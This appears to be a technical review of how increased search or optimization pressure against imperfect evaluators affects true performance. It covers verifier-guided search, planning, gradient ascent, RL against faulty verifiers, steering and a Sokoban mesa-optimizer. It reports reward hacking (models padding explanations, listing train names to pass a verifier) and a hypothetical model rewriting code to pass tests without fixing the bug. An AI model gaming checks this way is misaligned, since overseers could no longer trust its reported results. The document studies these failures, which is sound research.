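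A random choice would also discard usable steps, so counting these failures does not show that the verifier prefers bad ones. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the researchers kept candidates at random, with only a slight preference for high scores. On MATH, this kept at least one usable solution 6.1 percentage points more often than strict ranking did, and 11.2 points more often on the problems of unfamiliar difficulty. This may be because the top-ranked candidates resembled each other, so if one was wrong, the others probably were too.

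### Can noise explain the failures?

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, propose a mathematical explanation that treats a verifier's score as the sum of a partial solution's true value, a systematic error and random noise. The more unusable candidates there are, the more likely one of them is to get a very lucky score and beat every usable one. The search chooses among candidates at every step, and a single failure loses the correct answer for good. Joo and Klabjan prove a lower bound on the chance of failure at one step and show how these chances compound with depth.

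A simple version with only random noise helps show what this can explain. In this version, a usable step is better than an unusable one by twice the standard deviation of the noise, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring candidate.

| Candidates | Usable | Chance of keeping an unusable one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 29% |
| 64 | 1 | 62% |
| 64 | 8 | 7% |

The last two rows show why guided search does poorly on hard problems. Usable steps are rare, so there are many bad steps that the learned objective could score highly by chance.

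But on a given problem, generating more candidates also produces more usable ones. If one step in eight is usable, going from 8 candidates to 64 cuts the risk from 29% to 7%. Independent noise therefore explains failures on hard problems, but not why a verifier gets worse at the same step as candidates are added. That decline requires systematic errors, such as overrating a group of similar wrong steps.

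Joo and Klabjan address errors of this kind with a search that subtracts a larger penalty when the solutions it keeps are similar, assuming that the verifier makes similar errors about similar solutions. The penalty for keeping two identical solutions is about 1.4 times that for two unrelated ones. With the same verifier and a budget of 64, the change raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.6% to 78.8% for one language model and from 66.4% to 70.2% for another.

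Their results for ordinary guided search are more favourable than those of Yu and colleagues. They compared the final-answer accuracy of guided search and best-of-N, using the same process reward model for both.

| Language model and test | Best-of-N, budget 16 | Guided search, budget 16 | Best-of-N, budget 64 | Guided search, budget 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
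| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 66.4% |

Guided search performed better with the larger budget in all four comparisons, and in three of them it also improved relative to best-of-N. Two budgets are too few to show whether its performance would peak at a still larger budget. Still, the results suggest that much of guided search's earlier disadvantage came from measuring coverage, which rewards variety more than good selection.

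### More search with an unreliable score

In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) measured both the evaluator's reliability and the effect of more planning, using simulated robots and mazes. They tested two published systems, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, without changing their weights. Each system turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, and predicts how that representation will change under a sequence of actions. The user specifies a goal as an image. The planner scores each action sequence by the distance between its predicted final representation and that of the goal image, with smaller distances being better.

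The planner searches in rounds. In each round, it draws random action sequences, keeps the best-scoring few, and centres the next round's draws on their average. After the last round, the robot carries out the average of the best sequences. Zhang and Li compared a small budget of 5 rounds of 64 sequences (320 in total) with the published setting of 30 rounds of 300 (9,000 in total). They ran 144 episodes per condition. As a reference, they ran every final candidate in a simulator from the same starting state and checked whether it reached the goal.

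More search raised success rates considerably. In Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, a single plan from JEPA-WM succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with the small budget and 67.4% with the large one. A separate run with 1,920 sequences gave 48.6%. Success also rose in PointMaze, where a ball must move through a maze, and in Wall, where an agent must find the door between two rooms.

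| Task and budget (JEPA-WM) | Some final candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random final candidate succeeds | Executed plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% | 61.8% |
| PointMaze, large | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Push-T, small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% | 12.5% |
| Push-T, large | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| Wall, small | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% | 27.1% |
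| Wall, large | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% | 73.6% |

With the small budget, the score was a useful but unreliable guide to the final choice. In PointMaze, the candidates included a successful sequence in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scored candidate succeeded in only 56.2%. With the large budget, the top-scored candidate did no better than a random one from the same round. Selecting by score in earlier rounds had still helped, because it moved the whole group of candidates towards the goal. By the end, most candidates were similar, and the score no longer separated the good ones from the bad.

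Zhang and Li measured the quality of the score's choices by normalised regret. For each episode, take the true cost of the top-scored candidate, which is its final distance from the goal divided by the largest distance that counts as success. Subtract the cost of the best candidate available. Add these differences over all episodes, and divide by the total for an average candidate:

normalised regret = Σ(cost of top-scored − cost of best) / Σ(average cost − cost of best)

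Regret is 0 if the top-scored candidate is always the best one, and 1 if the candidate is chosen at random. For example, if the best candidate has a cost of 0.5, the average cost is 2.5 and the top-scored candidate has a cost of 1.7, the regret is (1.7 − 0.5)/(2.5 − 0.5) = 0.6. The table gives the results for JEPA-WM with the small budget, including two controls on the last round. It also includes MetaWorld, a robot-arm task that the researchers left out of the budget comparison.

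| Task | First round | Last round | Last round, observed outcome | Last round, swapped goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Push-T | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Wall | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| MetaWorld | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

In three of the four tasks, the score was clearly worse at choosing among the last round's candidates than among the first round's. This looks like search finding the evaluator's weak points, but ordinary noise would have a similar effect. The last round's candidates come from ones that had already scored well, so the scores in that round differ less and error accounts for more of the remaining difference. Zhang and Li give much the same explanation.

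The observed-outcome control replaces the predicted final image with the one each candidate actually produced in the simulator. This separates errors in the world model from errors in how the system measures closeness to the goal. In PointMaze the regret almost vanished, so poor prediction had caused nearly all of it. The regret hardly changed in Push-T, where most of it would have remained even with perfect predictions.

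The swapped-goal control scored the same observed outcomes against the previous episode's goal. Regret rose to about 1 or more in PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, so the score there depended on the actual goal and did not just favour actions that tend to work for any goal. In MetaWorld, regret was high with either goal, and the planner's own candidates never succeeded.

Search therefore produced large gains in Push-T even though its score had a regret of 0.58 on the small search's final candidates, more than halfway from a perfect choice to a random one. The score's errors may have done so little damage because each round of the large search averages the ten best sequences, which limits the influence of one badly overrated sequence, and later rounds can correct a mistake. Verifier-guided search, by contrast, cannot recover a solution it has discarded. The study did not test budgets above 9,000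 sequences, so performance could still decline at higher pressure.

New observations can also correct mistakes. Replanning after every action raised success in PointMaze with the small budget from 61.8% to 89.6%, but it also used more search because it called the planner six times per episode. In Push-T, putting the same total search into a single plan worked better than replanning, with 48.6% success against 36.1%. When a system replans, success rates alone may therefore hide both a poor evaluator and any harm from searching harder with it.

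Zhang and Li also tried to improve the score in PointMaze by training a new one to predict how many steps apart two states are. On a fixed set of candidates, the new score cut average regret from 2.64 to 1.33, on a measure that counted both speed and position. But when the planner used it to guide the search, success, which depended on position alone, fell from 33 of 48 episodes to 21. In most of the episodes where only the original score succeeded, the new score's plan ended closer to the goal than the original's when speed was included. The new score had guided the search toward a slightly different goal from the one used to judge success.

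## Varying gradient steps and steering strength

Best-of-N and planning can only select from what a generator produces. When the evaluator is a neural network, researchers can also compute its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. They can use the gradient to edit a finished output, guide a generator, or train one. Another technique, activation steering, adds a vector to a model's internal activations and may not involve an evaluator. These methods keep different things fixed, so experiments that use them don't all test the same thing.

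| Method | What changes | What stays frozen | Adjustable pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on an output | The output | The evaluator | Step size and number of steps |
| Guided generation | The output, while the generator is producing it | The evaluator and the generator's weights | Guidance weight |
| Policy training | The generator's weights | The evaluator | Number of training steps |
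| Activation steering | The generator's activations | The generator's weights | Strength of the added vector |

### Step size and step count

Gradient ascent starts from some input x and repeatedly applies the update

x ← x + η∇f(x),

where f is the frozen evaluator, ∇f(x) is its gradient at x, and η is the step size. The output is the value of x after a chosen number of steps.

Gradient ascent can go much further than sampling. Suppose the score depends on a single normally distributed feature of the output, and rises by one point for each standard deviation of that feature. The best of 60,000 samples is on average 4.27 standard deviations above the mean. Gradient ascent from the mean with a step size of 0.1 passes that point after 43 steps and reaches 10 standard deviations after 100. Sampling would take about 10^23 tries to find an output that extreme. Gradient ascent can therefore quickly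 reach inputs unlike any in the evaluator's training data.

Step size and step count both affect how far the search goes, but they are not interchangeable. Suppose the evaluator is f(x) = −x², which has its highest score at x = 0, and the search starts at x = 1, where the score is −1.

| Step size | Steps | Final x | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
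| 1.1 | 10 | 6.2 | −38 |

The two small step sizes give nearly the same result. With a step size of 1.1, every step overshoots the peak by more than the last, and the score gets worse. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) had this problem with real evaluators in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. When the step size was too large, the search no longer found inputs that the evaluator scored highly, so they used the largest step size at which the search still followed the gradient.

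If a researcher raises the step size and the reference score falls, the search may have stopped working. Fixing a small step size and varying the number of steps is safer. A single long run then gives the whole curve, because it includes every shorter run. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps should give nearly the same curve.

### Designs optimized against a learned model

Much of the evidence on gradient ascent comes from offline model-based optimization. Engineers train a network on a fixed set of designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, to predict each design's measured value. They then search for a design with a high predicted value, without testing any new designs during the search. The network is a frozen evaluator, and the design's real value is the reference score.

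*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses the term "objective hacking" for searches that exploit the network's errors away from its training data. It contrasts this setting with online optimization, in which engineers can test designs during the search. Online methods often try designs for which the model's predictions are uncertain, because the test results will be used to correct it. Offline methods get no such correction, so they tend to stay close to the training data.

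Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Design-Bench*, a set of eight benchmark tasks, that a search that stays too close to the data can miss the best designs, which usually lie at the edge of the data or beyond it. In their toy example, a design with coordinates x and y is worth −x² − y². Some designs in the data have a good x and others have a good y, and gradient ascent on a learned model combined the two into a design better than any in the data. But a search that can leave the data can also reach designs that the learned model badly overrates.

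Six of the benchmark's tasks have an exact reference, such as a robot simulator or a complete table of measurements. For the superconductor and drug-molecule tasks, the reference is itself a learned model, trained on more data than the evaluator.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues tested ordinary gradient ascent on seven tasks, most of which later appeared in the benchmark, and compared its results with the best design already in the data. Scores are normalised, and those for gradient ascent are averaged over eight trials.

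| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 0.565 | 0.293 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Hopper (robot controller) | 1.000 | 1.035 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 |
| DNA that binds a given protein | 0.439 | 0.977 |
| DNA that affects protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 |

Only the Ant result is clearly worse than the data. However, each gradient ascent score is the best reference score among 128 final designs, so most of the designs could have been poor without affecting it. Taking the best score suits an engineer who can afford to build 128 prototypes, but an average or median would be a better test of amplification.

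The paper's own method trains the evaluator not to overrate new designs, then freezes it. During training, it runs 50 steps of gradient ascent from known designs and penalises the evaluator for scoring the results highly compared with the known designs. On a normalised average over the seven tasks, this method scored 0.985 and ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.750. The true value of the designs from the paper's method was also less sensitive to the number of steps. Since both methods search by gradient ascent, these differences suggest that the ordinary evaluator's errors contributed to the poor results. The protection may not extend far beyond 50 steps, because the penalty only covered designs within that distance.

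Averaging the predictions of several networks raised the Ant score from 0.293 to 0.445, closing more than half of the shortfall. Many of the errors that gradient ascent exploited were therefore probably specific to individual networks.

### A mixed result in DNA design

In *Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) designed short DNA sequences that control gene activity. Their reference was a network trained on all the available data. The evaluator was trained on a random half of the data, excluding sequences whose measured activity was above a cutoff.

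In one run on yeast DNA, reinforcement learning used the evaluator to improve the sequences. The proxy and reference scores both rose until about iteration 80. After that, the proxy score jumped, while the reference score spiked briefly and then declined. This looks like a reversal, but it is a single run that the researchers chose as an illustration.

They also tried gradient ascent on human DNA. Each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters, so the sequence can't change by a small amount. Gradient ascent instead adjusts the probability of each letter at each position, and the most probable letters form the actual sequence. The evaluator's predictions rose throughout, and the reference score improved considerably at first. When the evaluator was trained on sequences below the 95th percentile of activity, the reference score of the actual sequences later fell. With a cutoff at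 the 60th percentile, they report a similar fall when the letter probabilities were scored instead. This is weaker evidence of harm, because real DNA has a single letter at each position rather than a mixture.

The researchers had expected much worse and could not explain the "surprisingly good results". Gradient ascent did less well in their comparison with five other methods. With the 60th-percentile cutoff, its top sequences ranked first for liver cells, fifth for blood cells and last for nerve cells. The reference is also a learned model, and its training data included all of the evaluator's, so it may have missed errors that the two networks shared.

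### Guiding a generator with a reward model

Guided generation applies the evaluator's gradient while the output is still taking shape. Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *TESS 2*, did this with a diffusion language model, which starts from random noise and refines every position in the answer together, typically over 100 steps. At each step, the model predicts the finished answer as a table Ŝ, with a number for every possible token at every position. A frozen reward model R, trained on human preferences, scores the prediction, and the method then applies

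Ŝ ← Ŝ + η∇R(Ŝ).

Here η is the guidance weight. The method then adds noise to the adjusted prediction, and the language model predicts the answer again. This tends to pull the answer back towards ordinary text. Gradient ascent on a finished output would not have this effect.

The reference was AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges answers to general instructions. A guidance weight of 0.25 raised the score by 3 points. Somewhat higher weights still helped a little, but very high weights produced answers that were mostly dashes, and the reward model still scored these answers highly.

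This is a clear case of strong search finding worthless outputs that the evaluator scores highly. To establish a reversal, researchers would also need to know whether the average reward kept rising over the range where the AlpacaEval score fell. The 3-point gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best weight using the same benchmark.

One possible reason for the failure is that the reward model receives blends of tokens during guidance. The method converts Ŝ into probabilities and averages the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the network. Ordinary text contains no such blends, so the reward model's gradient may be unreliable on them.

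Guidance acts at every refinement step, so adding steps means more adjustments, but it also affects the language model directly. In a sweep of step counts, accuracy on the GSM8K word problems kept improving up to 1,000 steps, while the AlpacaEval score fell considerably after 500 because the answers became repetitive. To vary only the pressure from the reward model, a researcher should keep the number of steps fixed and change the guidance weight. If the number of steps has to vary, a second sweep with the weight at zero would show how much of the change comes from the language model alone.

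### Training a policy against a faulty verifier

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the policy, the system that produces the outputs. Gao and colleagues found that the reference score followed a different curve under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N, but that score came from another reward model. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a task for which a program can calculate the true reward exactly.

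The task concerns rules that allow or block actions, such as an AI agent's use of a tool. Each decision depends on ten features of the situation, which can combine in 124,416 ways. A language model with 4 billion parameters must explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. A set of features is a sufficient reason if the decision stays the same however the other features change. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. The program can find every minimal reason by checking all the combinations.

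The true reward combines two measures. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using whichever minimal reason gives the highest figure. The reward is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision.

The researchers trained the same starting model for 150 steps against each of several deliberately faulty verifiers. The exact program also scored every output, but its scores affected training only in the control runs, which used it as the verifier. The table shows the true reward on 96 test cases from rules the model had not trained on. Before training, it was 0.731. Where a cell has two figures, they come from separate runs.

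| Training verifier | Final true reward | Average features cited, early → late | Steps with nothing to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 | 11, 24 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 | 68, 51 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 75 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 137 |
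| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 | 0, 0 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 | 16, 4 |
| Uses a language model to identify cited features | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 26 |

In the first run with the sufficiency verifier, the proxy score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact verifier from the same starting point produced large improvements, so the model could learn the task.

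The sufficiency verifier does not penalize unnecessary features, and the model learned to cite more of them. One late explanation cited eight features when three would have been enough to settle the decision. If those three are the only minimal reason, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, which gives a true reward of about 0.55. The sufficiency verifier would give it full marks. The researchers had predicted this kind of padding, and it also appeared with the recall-only verifier, which has a similar fault.

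The padding helps to distinguish an exploited error from other damage. Random misreadings also pushed the true reward below its starting value, but they produced no padding, and the noisy verifier's scores ended up lower than the true ones. Independent noise cannot make the expected result of best-of-N worse than no search, but reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, because a badly judged update changes the model itself.

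Several faults did little or no harm. A verifier that lacked one rule gave many wrong scores but usually still ranked the better explanation higher, and this training method learns mostly from rankings. Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two test explanations higher. The sufficiency verifier made this mistake 21% of the time, while the one that checked only the decision did no better than chance. Among the verifiers that made ranking mistakes, those that scored explanations too high on average did more damage for a given error rate than those that scored them too low.

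### A frozen evaluator with a changing policy

The number of training steps is a poor measure of pressure here. The training method compares several answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing from a step where they all get the same score. With the verifier that checked only the decision, only 13 of the 150 steps produced useful updates. The two sufficiency runs had 82 and 99.

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the final true reward after training with the exact verifier minus the final true reward after training with the faulty one. For the sufficiency verifier, damage averaged 0.218 over the two original runs. Of that, 0.140 was improvement that the exact verifier produced and the faulty one did not, and the remaining 0.078 was a fall from the starting value. Damage can therefore be positive even when training did not make the model worse.

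The researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software, two language models and various training settings. Damage was positive in all ten runs and more than two standard errors above zero in seven, but it ranged only from 0.017 to 0.096, much less than in the original runs. Changes to numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and the amount of training did not explain the difference. However, giving one of the models more initial training raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764 and the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, possibly because a model needs some skill at the task before it can exploit the verifier.

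Unlike best-of-N, training also changes the generator itself, so its effects outlast the search. The model trained on the sufficiency verifier still padded its explanations when the researchers gave it real access policies with unfamiliar features. It cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Because citing nearly everything lowers precision only slightly on these policies, its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of any model in the comparison. The padding was visible only in the separate precision figure.

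### Measuring the strength of a steering vector

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers pass to one another. Activation steering adds a vector to them while the model generates text, usually to strengthen or weaken a trait such as honesty. Researchers often compute the vector by subtracting the average activation on texts without the trait from the average on texts with it.

The length of an activation varies between models and layers, so a vector of a given length can be a large change in one place and a small one in another. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, therefore set the strength as a fraction λ of the activation's length:

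A ← A + λ‖A‖ × u/‖u‖,

where A is the activation, u is the steering vector and ‖ ‖ means length. If u is at right angles to A, a strength of 0.1 turns the activation by about 6 degrees, a strength of 0.5 by 27 degrees and a strength of 1 by 45 degrees.

Even relative steering strengths aren't comparable across models. Zai and colleagues varied the steering strength λ from −1 to +1 for eight personality traits and discarded any setting at which the model completed fewer than 80% of its tasks. The most effective remaining settings went as far as −0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, but all lay between −0.05 and 0.05 for Gemma-3-4B.

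An experiment on optimization pressure should keep the settings where the model breaks down, because the reversal may occur there. Discarding them is sensible when the aim is to find a usable steering strength.

### Why strong steering damages outputs

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured a steered model's preference for a trait separately from its ability to do the task. For each prompt, they took one answer with the trait and a matching answer without it. If the model gives these answers probabilities p and q, then

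preference = log(p/q)

utility = log((p + q) / (1 − p − q)).

Suppose steering changes p from 0.03 to 0.009 and q from 0.01 to 0.001. Preference doubles from 1.1 to 2.2, so the model leans much more towards the trait. But the combined chance of the two answers drops from 4% to 1%, and utility falls from −3.2 to −4.6.

In their sweeps, preference rose roughly in proportion to steering strength at first, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. The curves had similar shapes when the researchers scaled a learned change to the model's weights instead of adding a vector.

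They explain this by assuming that activations normally stay within a limited region, and that later layers handle them less reliably the further steering pushes them out of it. The formulas they derive from this assumption fit the measured curves well, which supports the explanation but does not test it directly. Their measure of utility depends on two particular answers, so it would fall if steering made the model prefer other, equally valid wordings.

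### Controls for a steering sweep

Even when the trait score rises with strength, a sweep therefore needs a separate measure of output quality at every setting. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards honesty or compassion after a malicious system prompt had told them to behave otherwise. A language model scored each answer separately for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers looked for settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence.

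Coherence in this study meant fluency, structure and grammar, so a well-written answer to the wrong question could still count as coherent. The researchers also ran general capability tests and checked for repetition over several turns of conversation. Adding the same vector to every activation reduced capabilities more than methods that adjusted only the activations on the wrong side of a boundary did. It also led to much more repetition between turns, which a test of single answers would have missed.

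The vector may also represent something other than the intended trait. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately took about 90% of the examples for each concept from one group of topics. An ordinary steering vector made from these examples had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so each unit of steering moved the activation 0.85 units towards the topic and 0.53 units in all other directions combined. The steering score, which combines the concept with fluency and following instructions, fell by 46%. Removing the topic direction from the vector restored the score. Raising the strength of such a vector mostly pushes the model towards the topic instead of the concept.

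Steering with random vectors of equal length can show how much damage comes from the size of the change alone. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of less than 0.02 with any given direction, so it barely affects the trait directly. If quality falls as much with random vectors as with the steering vector, the steering vector's direction is probably not the cause.

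Vectors for unrelated traits are a useful second control. A vector made from real texts follows directions in which activations normally vary, whereas a random vector may push activations outside their usual region sooner and do more damage. To use either kind as a control, researchers have to steer the model with it and measure the outputs. Zai and colleagues instead used unrelated traits to check how well pairs of steering vectors could reconstruct a third, which does not measure the side effects of steering.

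### When steering strength counts as pressure

Steering strength measures pressure on a fixed objective only if the steering direction comes from the evaluator. A researcher could build such a vector by taking the average activation on answers that a frozen reward model scores highly and subtracting the average on answers that it scores low. Raising the strength would then be a way to search for higher scores, provided that the reward model's score did rise. If the evaluator shares layers with the steered model, an unsteered copy should do the scoring, because otherwise the vector would also change the evaluator.

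Most steering vectors do not come from an evaluator. Herbster and colleagues found their honesty direction by training a classifier to separate activations on honest answers from those on dishonest ones. The direction was meant to counteract a prompt that told the model to deceive, and so to change what the model pursued. If behaviour worsens as the strength of such a vector increases, the cause may therefore be a changed objective. Freezing the weights does not prevent this if the objective depends on activations that the vector alters.

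The personality experiment is a borderline case. Zai and colleagues built their vectors from fictional characters with high and low scores on a questionnaire, then chose the strengths that most changed the steered model's score on it. The scoring formula was fixed and the direction came from its scores, as the argument requires. But the steered model filled in the questionnaire itself, so its answers could change without a matching change in its behavior elsewhere. Detecting such a mismatch would require a trusted reference, such as people's ratings of the model's ordinary conversations.

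Some vectors that don't come from an evaluator might still increase pressure. For example, a vector that made a model consider more options before answering could strengthen its search without changing its goal. To use it in this kind of experiment, researchers would need separate evidence that the goal had stayed the same.

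## Varying search inside the model

The original worry was about a single network that both contains an objective and searches for ways to achieve it. Researchers usually increase the search in such a network by running it for extra steps before it acts or, if it is a language model, by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning.

As with activation steering, freezing a network's weights does not guarantee that its objective stays fixed, because its activations change as it reasons. Suppose a language model tries to fix a bug and, after many failed attempts, rewrites the program so that it passes the tests without fixing the bug. Two explanations would fit the same final program. The model's objective may have been to pass the tests all along, in which case the longer search exposed an error that was already in the objective. Or the record of failed attempts, which is now part of the model's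 input, may have changed the objective.

### A network that plans without a planner

The best-understood case of search inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target tiles. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a 1.29-million-parameter network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network is recurrent, so it carries its internal state from one step to the next. Unlike MuZero, it has no built-in tree search.

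Researchers can give this network thinking steps by showing it the same picture repeatedly and ignoring the moves it proposes, so that its internal state keeps updating while the puzzle stays the same. On levels of medium difficulty, six thinking steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, but success dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

To see what changed during these steps, the researchers trained probes, simple formulas that read information from a network's activations. The best probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. With more thinking steps, the plans it read out grew longer and matched the network's later moves more closely.

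A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations to change the direction planned for a box. The box followed the edited plan 49% of the time. Some edits failed because they would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked 82.5% of the time, so the plan helps cause the moves.

Extra thinking mainly prevents greedy mistakes. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. The network also gains computing time by walking in circles early in a level, even though every step reduces its reward. Six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these circles. Setting thinking steps to zero therefore does not minimize the search, because the network can still add some by circling.

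### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning process in the weights. The network stores its plan in channels, which are grids of numbers the size of the board. In 59 of its 96 channels, a high number on a square generally means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. A plan forms in four stages:

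1. The network marks short path segments next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend the segments a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two paths would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

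The researchers argue that the numbers in these channels also work like a value function, an estimate of how good each move is. This learned value function does not quite match the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 points for each step. A longer route should therefore be worth less, but the channels do not take length into account. The network still tends to choose the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers exploited this to get the network to take the longer of two routes.

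They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that runs its own search to meet an objective. The 2024 paper, by contrast, had found no sign that the network generates several plans, estimates the value of each and picks the best, though the researchers had low confidence in this negative result. The two accounts are compatible if "search" can include local competition between path segments.

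The mismatch over route length is harmless in Sokoban, but it complicates any attempt to vary search while holding the objective fixed. This network favors short routes because of how its search runs, so altering the search could change which route it favors even if the value function stayed the same.

### The experiment this network would allow

The Sokoban network could support a direct test of the original worry. If every target in the training levels were pink with a white border, and the designers cared only about the pink, the network could learn to seek pink tiles, bordered tiles or some mixture for the same training reward. Learning anything other than pink would be pseudo-alignment, as in the maze where every door was red.

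After training, the researchers would freeze the weights and build levels where some tiles are pink and others have the border. They would run each level with different numbers of thinking steps and count the boxes that end up on each kind of tile. The number of boxes on pink tiles is the reference score.

The layout of the levels matters. Suppose the network values both kinds of tile but prefers bordered ones. If the pink tiles are easy to reach and the bordered ones require a long plan, a network with little time might fill the pink tiles because it has found nothing better. With more thinking steps, it might find the longer plan and leave the pink tiles empty. The reference score would then fall as the search improved. Hubinger and colleagues predicted this for an agent whose good behaviour depends on a limited search.

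Two controls would help interpret such a fall. Testing the network on levels with only one kind of tile would show how thinking time affects its skill at reaching each kind. The researchers could also read the channels that represent targets to check whether the network's response to pink and bordered tiles changes during the thinking steps. If it did, the extra time would have changed the objective as well as the search. Few other networks are understood well enough for this check.

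The outcome is hard to predict. Short routes connect first and suppress competing routes, so the network might settle on the pink tiles however many thinking steps it runs. But extra steps do help it avoid greedy mistakes, which suggests that it can sometimes revise an early choice. The usable range is also narrow, since the success rate drops slightly after 16 steps.

The main experiments in the two Sokoban papers test the network on the goal it was trained for, so they do not settle this question. Taufeeque and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained networks pursued goals their designers had not intended, and they released their network partly to encourage research on identifying a model's goal.

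### More reasoning and more shortcuts

Language models allow a less controlled version of this test. Many have a reasoning-effort setting, and raising it usually makes them write more before answering. Some were also trained with verifiers that have known faults.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave models 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and states which trains are eastbound. The model must write a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A simple verifier checks only that the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so it also passes an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name.

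To detect this shortcut, the researchers renamed every train and car and checked the same answer again, which a real rule passes but a list of the old names fails. The simple verifier gives a proxy score, and the renamed puzzle gives a reference score for the same output. This table shows GPT-5-mini's results as percentages calculated from the paper's figures for four levels of difficulty.

| Reasoning effort | Tokens used | Passes simple verifier | Finds a real rule | Uses a shortcut | Shortcuts as a share of puzzles without a real rule |
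|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 million | 55% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 4.9 million | 71% | 68% | 3% | 10% |
| High | 13.1 million | 88% | 80% | 8% | 40% |

The gap between the two scores widened with effort because of a specific error. But there was no reversal, because the model also found many more real rules. It found a real rule for 8% of the hardest quarter of puzzles at low effort and 44% at high effort. Most shortcuts probably replaced wrong answers, though the published totals are not detailed enough to tell whether some replaced real rules that the model would have found with less effort.

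### A magnified error or a new strategy?

Listing the trains takes little skill, and GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, used this shortcut on 368 puzzles, while the full GPT-5 used it on only 4. This is evidence against the explanation that GPT-5-mini always aims to pass the verifier and that more reasoning makes it better at finding ways to do so. If low effort had merely limited the model's ability to find the shortcut, the weakest model would be unlikely to use it most.

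More reasoning may instead help the model detect that it has failed. At low effort it may submit a wrong rule without checking it, while at high effort it may test the rule against the examples, find that it fails, and fall back on a list that fits. The objective would be the same, but only the longer search would reveal that it favors a list over an honest failure. The model may also have learned different habits for different effort settings, in which case changing the setting would change the objective.

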